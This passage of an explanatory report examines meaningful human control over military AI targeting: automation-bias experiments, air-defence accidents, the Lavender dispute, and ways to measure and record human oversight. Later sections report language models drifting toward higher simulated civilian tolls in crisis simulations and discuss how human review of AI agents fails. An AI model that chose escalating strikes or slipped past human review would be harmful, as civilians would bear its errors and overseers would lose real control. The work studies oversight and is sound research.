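Critics have long complained that nobody can apply a standard as loose as "meaningful". Liu and Xu note that the concept has no universally accepted definition and that the United States considers it subjective and ambiguous. In the September debate, Panama said human control was neither new nor vague, because states had discussed it in depth for more than ten years. Yet participants in the same debate disagreed about whether all the listed measures were required. Canada said they were not cumulative obligations, while the ICRC said every one was required for every autonomous weapon, even if the details varied.

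A vague standard of human control is tolerable on paper, because the law of war already relies on loose standards. Proportionality forbids "excessive" harm without giving a number, and commanders still apply it. Such words become clearer as military manuals, courts and public debate deal with real cases. For this to happen with human control, outsiders would need to be able to examine cases, but militaries seldom publish how officers reached their decisions. The vagueness could become a serious problem if each state interprets the standard in private. Türkiye has already put on record that it accepts the references to control on the understanding that they create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

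The opposite complaint is that real control would defeat the point of autonomy. Singapore objected on these grounds to a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Its example was air defence, where threats may arrive within seconds and no human could intervene meaningfully. Hepworth and colleagues make a similar complaint about micro-management.

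The ICRC holds that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A ship's crew can meet that standard by switching on its defences in a stretch of sea where anything approaching at missile speed is almost certainly a missile. The standard works well for air defence, but it is much less helpful for a weapon sent into a town to look for fighters, because its users cannot know before launch who will have surrendered by the time it arrives. The ICRC accepts that control and autonomy conflict in such weapons, and would have militaries give them up.

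The need for speed is also a weaker argument when the target is a building than when it is an incoming missile, which has to be stopped before it hits. In the officer's case, the army may have chosen the three minutes because it wanted to strike many targets that day. If so, it could choose to give her longer. When an attacker's own plan creates the deadline, the attacker also has to justify the lack of time for judgement.

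### Purpose, threshold and institution

Nobody has settled which purpose of human control should come first when several conflict. The UN text emphasises legal compliance, campaigners often put dignity or accountability beside it, and armed forces tend to stress effectiveness within the law. Data on error rates would help a military that cares only about safety choose a design, but could not show how much accuracy to give up so that a person considers each death.

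It is also unsettled how much control is enough. The ICRC points out that the UN measures set no maximum area or time for an autonomous weapon. A single figure would make little sense for both a minefield at sea and a drone over a city, but without any figures a state can call almost any limit sufficient. Similarly, the tests for officers require understanding but don't specify whether an officer must know how the software weighs its sources or only when it tends to fail. Researchers could measure what officers know and how often they catch errors, but someone would still have to decide what level is good enough.

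Perhaps the hardest question is whether control by an institution can replace control by an individual. The United Kingdom warned the UN group that a narrow focus on one moment in a weapon's life would miss important forms of governance. Ekelhof's pilot shows why, since no single person in a modern air force knows everything that a responsible strike requires. But the Minab reports show how knowledge divided among many people can fail to reach those who need it. The institution had the decisive fact, but the analyst's 2019 correction never reached the targeting staff, and apparently nobody who could have stopped the strike knew of it.

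If the aim is safety, a well-run institution might be enough, since it doesn't matter who catches a mistake as long as someone does. Tracing requires more, because one person must both understand the system and recognise that others may hold them responsible. On the view that a human being must recognise the victim as human, an institution cannot do this on a person's behalf, however it is organised.

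## Do people keep their own judgement when a machine names a target?

An officer who approves targets from a screen exercises judgement only if she would refuse a bad one. Psychologists describe two errors people make when a machine advises them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow the advice when it is wrong, or to miss what the machine fails to flag, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice that is right.

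*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms of automation bias. An error of commission means acting on a wrong output, for example when software labels a bus as a troop carrier and the officer approves the strike. An error of omission means failing to act because the machine gave no alert. If staff at Central Command did rely on Maven to flag old intelligence before the Minab strike, they made an error of omission.

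Following a machine's advice is a bias only when people rely on it more than its reliability justifies. If the software is right 95% of the time and an officer alone would be right 80% of the time, she should usually follow it. To identify bias, researchers need to know how good the advice was and what else the person could see.

### Two air-defence accidents

On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew fired on the system's recommendation and killed the two airmen aboard, according to Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications*. Another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F-18. The news site Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches, including the two that hit these allied aircraft.

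The Army had prepared its Patriot crews to trust the system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that official guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode and that training relied on rote drills. Patriot also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode that required a person to confirm the launch, and someone did confirm it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system".

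Enemark (2025), in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, suggests a different reason for over-reliance. When events move too fast to follow, people may feel they have no choice but to trust the machine. He thinks this probably caused some of the Patriot shootings. A crew in that position may fire despite having doubts.

In the standard example of the opposite error, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian patrol boats at the time. The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter jet. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat this as a bias against the machine, because the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

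The *Los Angeles Times* article *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, which covered the official inquiry, gives a narrower account, in which the crew misread Aegis data on the plane's altitude, speed and bearing. The officer who led the inquiry suspected stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data". If the sailors thought Aegis showed a descending jet, they believed they were acting on its information rather than distrusting it. The Vincennes is therefore a weak example of algorithm aversion, though it shows how people under attack can see what they expect to see.

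It also shows that scepticism about a machine does not necessarily make people slower to shoot. The Navy, unlike the Army, preferred human decisions to automated ones, and several sailors took part in identifying each aircraft. But a Navy training manual from 1991 warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might malfunction, and told crews short of time to assume that any aircraft that did not reply correctly was an enemy.

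Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes both accidents partly to the way the military buys and develops software. It groups them with the 2017 collision of the USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to the ship's navigation software. On this reading, blaming operator bias can hide a designer's mistake. Operator bias and bad design can also both contribute to an accident, and the think tank CNAS (2017) described the Patriot shootings as a complex mix of human and machine failures. Accidents rarely show how much each cause contributed, because so many things go wrong at once, whereas experiments can vary one condition at a time.

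### A robot that gave random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated drone mission with 12 rounds. In each round, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with either a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, rated their confidence, heard a robot's opinion and answered again. Finally, they chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

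The robot said it could process such images but might make mistakes. It did not actually analyse them, and it disagreed with the participant in half the rounds, whether or not the participant was right. Participants did not learn during the task which answers were correct. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike.

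In Experiment 1, 135 students identified 72.1% of the targets correctly before hearing the robot. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy in those rounds fell to 53.8%, little better than chance. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared as a life-size projection.

Experiment 2 repeated the task online with 423 adults and three virtual robots. Participants reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. They reversed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with the most human-like robot and in 65.1% with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box. The small difference suggests that the finding does not depend on a human-like robot, which matters because military software looks much more like the text box.

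These drops in accuracy are only for rounds where the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people almost always kept their first answer, so their accuracy over the whole task probably fell about half as much.

The participants did not simply obey the robot. In Experiment 1, those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been 66% confident on average, compared with 49% for those who changed it. In both experiments, people were less likely to change a correct answer than a wrong one. They were also less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies. Holbrook and colleagues infer that bad advice may more easily dissuade people from harming someone than persuade them to do it.

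Deferring may also have been reasonable. Someone who is barely more than half sure and believes that a robot can process images has a reason to listen to it. The robot's frequent disagreement might have made people suspicious of it, or it might have made them think they were bad at the task. The experiments therefore show how readily people defer to an adviser they cannot check, but not that people ignore clear evidence.

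### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

The task in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) was easier to check. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using a guide to features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds of seven or ten seconds each, with the aircraft partly hidden.

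In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random.

In the aircraft task, people changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This rate isn't directly comparable with the much higher one in the drone task, where Holbrook and colleagues counted only rounds in which the advice disagreed with the person's first answer. The advice in the aircraft task should have matched the first answer about half the time, leaving no reason to switch, so the rate after a disagreement was probably closer to 45%.

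Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on people's background in AI, which they measured with a single index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with some background and fell to 16% among those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

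However, the switching rate includes both people who accept a good correction and people who abandon a right answer, so the low rate at the top of the index could reflect better judgement or stubbornness. Another result suggests better judgement, at least among participants who had done badly in practice. Their accurate use of the AI's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. But few people had deep knowledge of AI, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions on it correctly.

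The survey also suggests that the problem may not be specific to machines. People followed the human analyst more often than the AI when both had extensive testing and training, but preferred the AI when both were still undergoing testing. If an army replaced its software with human analysts, officers might defer to them too.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

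Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%. Both figures understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because the totals appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, the paper's statistical model gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, so cadets made this error less than half as often on either measure.

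The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. This conclusion is doubtful because the number of rounds is about what one would expect if the researchers counted every easier round with AI advice, even when the advice confirmed the person's first answer. Someone who was right at first and kept their answer would then count as having rejected the advice. If about half the advice was correct, the published rates would mean that people rejected correct advice roughly nine times in ten, which is hard to believe unless many of them already agreed with it.

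It is also unclear why the cadets followed wrong advice less often. The researchers suggest that their training helped, because cadets learn about AI and practise making decisions with serious consequences. But the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the civilians' 52%. They took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed it. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. In that analysis, AI background made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that knowing more about AI protected the cadets. Selection, general military training or greater effort might explain the result instead.

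Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still undergoing testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the description did not predict accuracy in the experiment, because both kinds of adviser were right or wrong at random. Relying on such descriptions would help officers only if their army described its tests honestly.

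### Why the results differ, and what they leave out

| | Drone task | Nine-country survey | Cadet comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 135 students, then 423 online adults | 9,000 adults | 236 cadets and 702 civilians |
| Could they check the advice? | No, the symbol had disappeared | Mostly in the easier rounds | Yes, in the rounds used to measure errors |
| Feedback | None | In practice only | In practice only |
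| Adviser's description | Able to process images, but fallible | Extensively tested or still in testing | Extensively tested or still in testing |
| What the researchers counted | Reversals after a disagreement | Changes after any advice | Wrong advice followed |

The most important difference is probably that people identifying aircraft could compare a picture with a guide, whereas those in the drone task had only a fading memory to set against the robot's opinion. The aircraft group had also practised with feedback, which gave them some idea of their own ability. The talking robots in the drone task also put social pressure on participants by repeating their disagreement before a participant decided whether to fire.

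Participants had weak incentives to answer correctly, because none of their rewards depended on it. The students received course credit, the online participants in the drone task received $4.50, and the cadets received a tiny bonus towards their course grade for completing the survey.

In all three studies the advice was wrong about half the time. No military would keep software that bad, so the more realistic danger is a system that seldom fails. An officer who has seen 500 good recommendations has little reason to study the next one closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy.

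A medical-themed experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) came closer to this situation. Students sorted images of cells by their predominant colour. A simulated AI labelled 50 of 60 images correctly but mislabelled all ten that had one particular mixture of colours. Students with the AI misjudged 2.21 of those ten on average, compared with 0.69 for students without it. In two follow-up experiments, people continued to make the AI's mistakes after the researchers had switched it off. An outdated military database might produce similarly consistent errors, and analysts who absorbed them could repeat them when working without the software.

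None of the three military-themed studies tested serving officers. Experience may help, but AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports from tests in healthcare that experts also often struggle to recognise and recover from an AI's mistakes. The studies also did not test teams, in which a colleague might catch an error or make objecting harder. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it provides little evidence about people's judgement in the tenth hour of a shift. No participant could kill anyone, or lose a comrade by being too cautious.

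The aircraft task also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. Even a perfect result would therefore not show that officers notice when a warning is missing.

### The dispute over Lavender and Gospel

The best-known dispute about human review in combat arose from Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli military used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected fighters. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with unnamed intelligence officers, that Gospel marked buildings and Lavender marked people. The magazine said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

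Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. Such software typically scores each candidate, and someone has to set the score at which a candidate counts as a target. A lower threshold produces more targets and usually a larger share of mistakes.

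If officers approved names in seconds, the human check may have failed because of automation bias or because they were not given enough time to do it properly. If commanders chose a low threshold, they exercised judgement, but over a whole class of people at once, and they accepted more errors as policy. An officer who then applied the threshold as ordered would not be showing a psychological bias. Kahn and colleagues would similarly blame senior commanders for orders to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

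Both accounts could be partly true, since a low threshold sends more wrong names to the reviewers and hurried reviewers catch fewer of them. Distinguishing between the accounts would require data on thresholds, review times and rejection rates, which Israel has not published. The original reports rely on anonymous officers, and the rebuttal by Kahn and colleagues is a footnote that relies on one newspaper's investigation.

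An example with invented numbers shows how the threshold for recommending a target interacts with human review. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 5% of them wrong, and reviewers reject 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. They reject 20 of the 50 wrong targets and let 30 through, and they also reject 95 of the 950 right ones. The table compares this case with no review, with stricter reviewers who reject 80% of the wrong targets and 20% of the right ones, and with a lower threshold that produces 2,000 recommendations, 10% of them wrong.

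| Hypothetical case | Wrong recommendations | Wrong targets approved | Right targets rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Review | 50 | 30 | 95 |
| Stricter reviewers | 50 | 10 | 190 |
| Lower threshold, original reviewers | 200 | 120 | 180 |

The lower threshold quadruples the number of wrong targets that pass review, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. A commander could therefore make the campaign much more dangerous for civilians and still truthfully say that the quality of review has not changed.

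The original reviewers reject 115 recommendations, of which only 20 are wrong. An officer who learned the outcomes would find that most of her refusals had been mistakes, and might well start to refuse less often. Yet her unit's refusals cut the share of wrong targets among those approved from 5% to 3.4%.

The consequences of each error determine whether it is worth losing 95 right targets to stop 20 wrong ones. A strike on a house full of civilians cannot be undone. Analysts can often look at a rejected building again the next day, but a rejected rocket launcher may fire and drive off.

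### What might reduce over-reliance

**Training.** By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a US-led political declaration on military AI, under which states should train personnel to understand the systems' limits and so reduce the risk of automation bias. The Patriot crews show that the kind of training matters, since their drills taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The cadets' results are encouraging but don't prove that training caused them.

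Practising without the machine may not be enough either. In their third experiment, Vicente and Matute had one group sort 40 images unaided before the biased AI joined in. They misjudged about 7% of the critical images on their own and 37% with the AI, so the practice did not visibly protect them. Across the experiment, 80.7% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, but an officer can know that a system is fallible without knowing which of its recommendations to doubt.

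**Recording one's own judgement first.** Reviewers could write down their own view before they see the machine's. Participants in the drone and aircraft tasks all did this, and many still deferred to the machine, so it doesn't fully solve the problem. It may help somewhat, but these studies didn't test that, because they had no comparison group that saw the advice first. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced over-trust in AI. They suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only on request.

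It is harder for an officer to judge a target independently when the software finds it, because she cannot form a view about one building among thousands before something draws her attention to it. She could perhaps examine images of that building mixed with images of others, without knowing which ones the software had marked. That would take time and staff, which the military may have bought the software to save.

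Software can explain a recommendation, for instance by listing the data that influenced it most. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews 37 studies, whose findings conflict. Some researchers found that documents describing a model's training data and known biases reduced automation bias, but others found no effect. Showing people evidence against a recommendation led them to consider the recommendation for longer in some studies and only added mental work in others. Overloaded users may either accept whatever the system recommends or stop using it. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute much of the conflict to poorly described tasks and too little testing with the people who would use the systems.

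Kahn and colleagues cite another review, by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to check the output independently. Simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. So a recent photograph and the date of the last check might help a targeting officer more than an explanation of how the software weighted its sources. This idea fits the contrast between the drone and aircraft tasks, though no experiment has tested it with targeting staff.

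Experience with driver-assistance software suggests that alerts alone are a weak safeguard. Investigators found that the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Tesla added more prominent alerts to two million cars in 2023, and a few months later, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, regulators opened a new investigation into the system and that update. Soldiers are better trained than most drivers, but staff also reportedly dismissed repeated warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike.

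Some military researchers have considered brain–computer interfaces that would help people keep up with AI. Enemark examines the idea for fighter pilots who each supervise up to five armed drones. He accepts that an interface might let a pilot intervene sooner, but argues that the harm to the pilot's moral agency, and to their protection if captured, would outweigh this benefit. An air force could instead give each pilot fewer drones to supervise.

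## Can human control be measured and recorded?

Parts of human control can be measured. A tester can hide false targets among real ones and count how many an officer rejects, or compare the time she has to check a target with the time a proper check takes. No armed force appears to have published such figures for a targeting system it uses in war, so the available numbers come from simulations and civilian work.

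### What a test has to observe

Liu and Xu cite a nearly testable definition of control, in which people can make informed choices in adequate time and those choices influence what the AI system does. Testing this for the officer with three minutes to approve a strike on a building would require checking whether she had the time and information to decide, whether she knew where the software tends to go wrong, and whether refusing would have stopped the strike.

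*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets similar conditions for catching a machine's errors: the error must be detectable, the overseer must be able to spot it, and the intervention must work. A review can fail any of these conditions. Even a careful officer can't tell that a target is a school if the record under review describes it as a barracks, and a correct refusal achieves little if headquarters then sends the target to a colleague.

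*Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) reports that many systems rely on a person to fix machine errors, but that testers generally don't check effectively whether people do so. It adds that software with 95% reliability may do worse in use than software with 90% if people struggle to correct its mistakes. To illustrate with invented catch rates, the 95% software would make 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and reviewers who caught 20% of them would leave 40. The 90% software would make 100 errors, but reviewers who caught 70% would leave 30.

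### Counting planted errors

The most direct measure is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Suppose a tester mixes 200 false targets into a larger set and the reviewers catch 150, a catch rate of 75%. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200), or about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about two standard errors either side of the catch rate, from about 69% to 81%.

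This calculation assumes that the 200 results are independent. They probably aren't if ten reviewers judged 20 false targets each, because some people are better at the job than others. If results from the same reviewer have a modest correlation of 0.1, the interval widens to about 65% to 85%. More reviewers would narrow it, but Helmer and colleagues say that testers can get tens of participants at best for most systems.

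A catch rate also means little by itself, since a reviewer who rejects every target catches every false one. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, combines the catch rate with the share of right targets that the reviewer wrongly rejects. It converts both shares to positions on a normal curve, and the distance between them is called d′. A reviewer who catches 75% of false targets and wrongly rejects 10% of right ones has a d′ of about 2.0. If she wrongly rejected 40%, her d′ would be about 0.9, because much of her catch rate would come from rejecting targets so often.

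Even a precise result may not carry over to combat. Like the experiments on automation bias, this kind of test lacks the fatigue and danger of war, and false targets are probably far more common in the test than in real operations. The test also includes only the kinds of error that testers thought to plant.

An experiment with civilian programmers suggests that how often people catch errors depends heavily on which errors a test uses. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six tasks each with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results (39%), but the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A test with only the easiest defect would have given a rate nearly twice the overall average.

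Taking the test also changed how people performed. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier work had turned out. Officers who have just completed an exercise full of planted errors may likewise be more alert than they will be a month later.

### Time, understanding and influence

A tester can measure how long experienced reviewers take to check a target properly without a deadline, then compare this with the time they get in operations. Twenty reviewers on eight-hour shifts have a total of 9,600 minutes a day. If a proper check takes 12 minutes and they receive 1,000 targets a day, they can check only 800 properly. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) treats the time left and the time needed as things a robot swarm's operator must also track during a task.

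Having enough time doesn't guarantee a good check. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They may have spent some of the extra time reading more closely, but repairing a defect also takes time.

**Understanding.** A quiz on the training manual would test whether an officer remembers the software's limits, but not whether she can apply them. Asking her to predict where the software will be wrong in new cases would be more informative. Dissanayake and colleagues told their participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, yet most hidden defects went undetected.

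Confidence ratings are a poor substitute for a comprehension score. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it.

**Influence.** An army could count how often its officers overrule the software. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a more refined measure and apply it to a hypothetical autonomous weapon with a human reviewer. Their formula is

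human share = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

where Y is the machine's classification, Z is whether the system attacks, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula gives the fraction of the uncertainty about the attack that remains once one knows what the machine recommended. If the officer always follows the machine, nothing remains and her share is zero.

Suppose the machine classifies half of all objects as targets, and the officer overrules it one time in ten, equally often in each direction. Her share of the influence on the pattern of attacks is then 47%, although she changed only 10% of the decisions. If she overrules it one time in 100, her share is 8%, although she changed only 1% of the decisions.

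In Douer and Meyer's calculations, the human share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects. They conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can mislead, because the human may make the final decision and still change very little. The calculations assume that the person has a separate source of information, such as her own view of the scene, but an officer who sees only what the software shows her has none.

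The formula gives an officer credit for any departure from the machine, whether or not it was sound, so an officer who tossed a coin for each target would score 100%. An officer's influence score therefore has to be read together with her catch rate.

None of these figures shows whether a refusal stops a strike. A tester could instruct officers to refuse certain dummy targets, then measure how long the system takes to respond and check whether anyone resubmits those targets.

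### What TNO and DARPA have tried

At TNO, a Dutch research organisation, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, proposed three measures for laboratory tests:

- how much control people feel they have, according to questionnaires and interviews;
- whether they had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation to make the right decision;
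- whether they judge afterwards that the team's behaviour was ethically appropriate.

Judgements made afterwards have an obvious weakness, because someone who took part in an attack has reasons to believe it was right.

TNO tried out the approach with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town where an explosion had occurred. They worked with an unarmed, dog-shaped robot on a search and rescue mission. Some said they felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. Several wanted human control, but not if it meant approving many of the robot's actions. The designers added requirements to show the robot's location and activity and to limit communication. They also suggested relying more on instructions that people give before the mission. The published results are the soldiers' comments, with no scores on the three measures.

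DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a more ambitious programme called ASIMOV. It aims to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it (DARPA, *ASIMOV*). When DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts in December 2024, the programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." According to Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, the programme has two phases over 24 months, so it may be close to its end, but DARPA's page lists no results.

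*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that probably came out of this work. DARPA funded it, and some of its developers work at Kitware, one of the seven contractors. Others work at Duality, which Military Embedded Systems describes as a partner of another contractor, CoVar.

REBAR rates the difficulty of each simulated situation from 0 to 100. For recognising a vehicle, for example, it rates the light, rain, fog and the drone's altitude separately, then uses the lowest of the four ratings. A drone that passes in thick fog but no rain therefore gets a low score. Each result has a difficulty score and a "confidence" figure, which is the share of checks the drone passed. Both matter, because the score can rise after a failure. In the developers' worked example, a system that passes every check scores 30. When it fails the easiest check in another run, it scores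 50, while its confidence falls from 100% to about 67%.

Diller and colleagues tested a simulated drone in 215 configurations as it searched for objects such as a mobile radar. It recognised vehicles and people well and usually completed its mission. But even in easy conditions, it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, a fault that measuring mission success alone would have missed. The researchers concluded that it should not be deployed where civilians are likely to be present.

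However, REBAR tests the machine rather than a person's control over it, and the difficulty ratings mostly concern how hard it is to see or classify things. The hardest moral choices can arise even when visibility is perfect, for instance when a legitimate target stands beside a family. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) deals more directly with such trade-offs, using simulations to weigh the protection of a force against proportionality, but its synthetic case assumes that the weapon already recognises targets reliably.

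Researchers still have no agreed test for meaningful human control. In November 2026, *Crisis Governance at the Joints* listed as an open question how to distinguish meaningful human control over robot swarms from merely procedural control.

### What a strike record would need

An attack involves many decisions, so a later inquiry has to reconstruct what many people knew. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the process into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the attack itself. A log of the final click covers very little of this. A fuller record would contain at least the following:

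| Item in the record | What it could help an inquiry establish |
|---|---|
| Every source behind the target, its date, and who last confirmed the building's use | Whether someone in the military already had information that contradicted the entry |
| The software's version and settings, the exact data it received and its output | Whether it misread good data or correctly processed bad data |
| The images, warnings and casualty estimates on the officer's screen, and when she opened them | What she could have known |
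| Her training, her other targets that shift, the deadline and who set it | Whether she had a fair chance to check |
| The decision, its reasons, any legal advice or objections, and any resubmission after a refusal | Who could have stopped the strike, and whether refusals took effect |
| The weapon's path, sensor data and actions after launch | Whether it attacked what the commander had approved |
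| Later images and reports of civilian harm | When the military learned of a mistake, and who learned of it |

The military should also keep records of the targets that reviewers reject. Without these records, nobody can estimate how often reviewers reject wrong recommendations in real operations. Someone outside the unit needs a copy that the unit cannot alter.

Some of this recording is already possible in simulation. REBAR's software logs a drone's position, the objects it recognises and the decisions it makes, which lets investigators tell whether an error came from perception or reasoning.

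Recording what a person understood is harder. Dissanayake and colleagues fitted the programmers in their study with eye-tracking glasses and watches that measured heart activity. Neither device reliably showed whether someone had found a defect. The amount of typing and mouse movement didn't either, once the researchers allowed for time on the task. People who caught defects spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A log can therefore prove that a warning was on the screen for 40 seconds, but investigators would still have to ask the officer how she understood it.

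### Why results go out of date

Secrecy limits what outsiders can check. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) had to infer how armed forces probably use some systems because so many details are classified. They also warn that criticism of one type of military AI may not apply to another. For example, a catch rate for software that finds vehicles in images would be of little use in judging software that ranks people by their phone records. Militaries have a legitimate reason for some of this secrecy, since an enemy who knew which decoys reviewers miss could build more of them.

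Software updates can make even honestly conducted tests obsolete. Michael Boardman of Britain's defence laboratory, one of Helmer's co-authors, says that a system must be retested whenever its use or environment changes, possibly at short notice in the war zone. The version in the field may also differ from the one tested. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers compressed models to fit the limited hardware that troops carry, or removed information from the scenarios.

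Language models are also hard to test because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. If it wrongly recommends a certain building as a target in one run out of 100, a tester who tries the case once has a 99% chance of missing the error. The tester would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

A model's behaviour can also drift during a long task. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1) chose military actions in 90 simulated crises. The average simulated civilian toll of their strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase that a test of only the opening turns would have missed. One model chose 0.90 civilian targets per simulation and another 3.47. These are older models, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

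The problem grows with agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, such as searching databases, comparing images and drafting a target file. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of error, about 40% of the files will contain at least one error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can retain a mistake and reuse it in later steps. The officer may see only a polished file, with no sign of where the errors occurred.

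*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance and reviews of finished output miss errors. Testers can at least measure how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%.

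Reviewers may also learn to satisfy whatever their superiors measure. If an army rewards reviewers for a high catch rate, they can refuse more targets. If it sets a minimum review time, they can leave a file open while they do something else. If it expects a certain number of refusals, they can refuse the least important targets. Testers can make this harder by varying the planted errors and counting wrongful refusals. But planting false targets in a live system is dangerous, because one that a reviewer approves could be passed to a weapon.

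### Does a second AI check add to human control?

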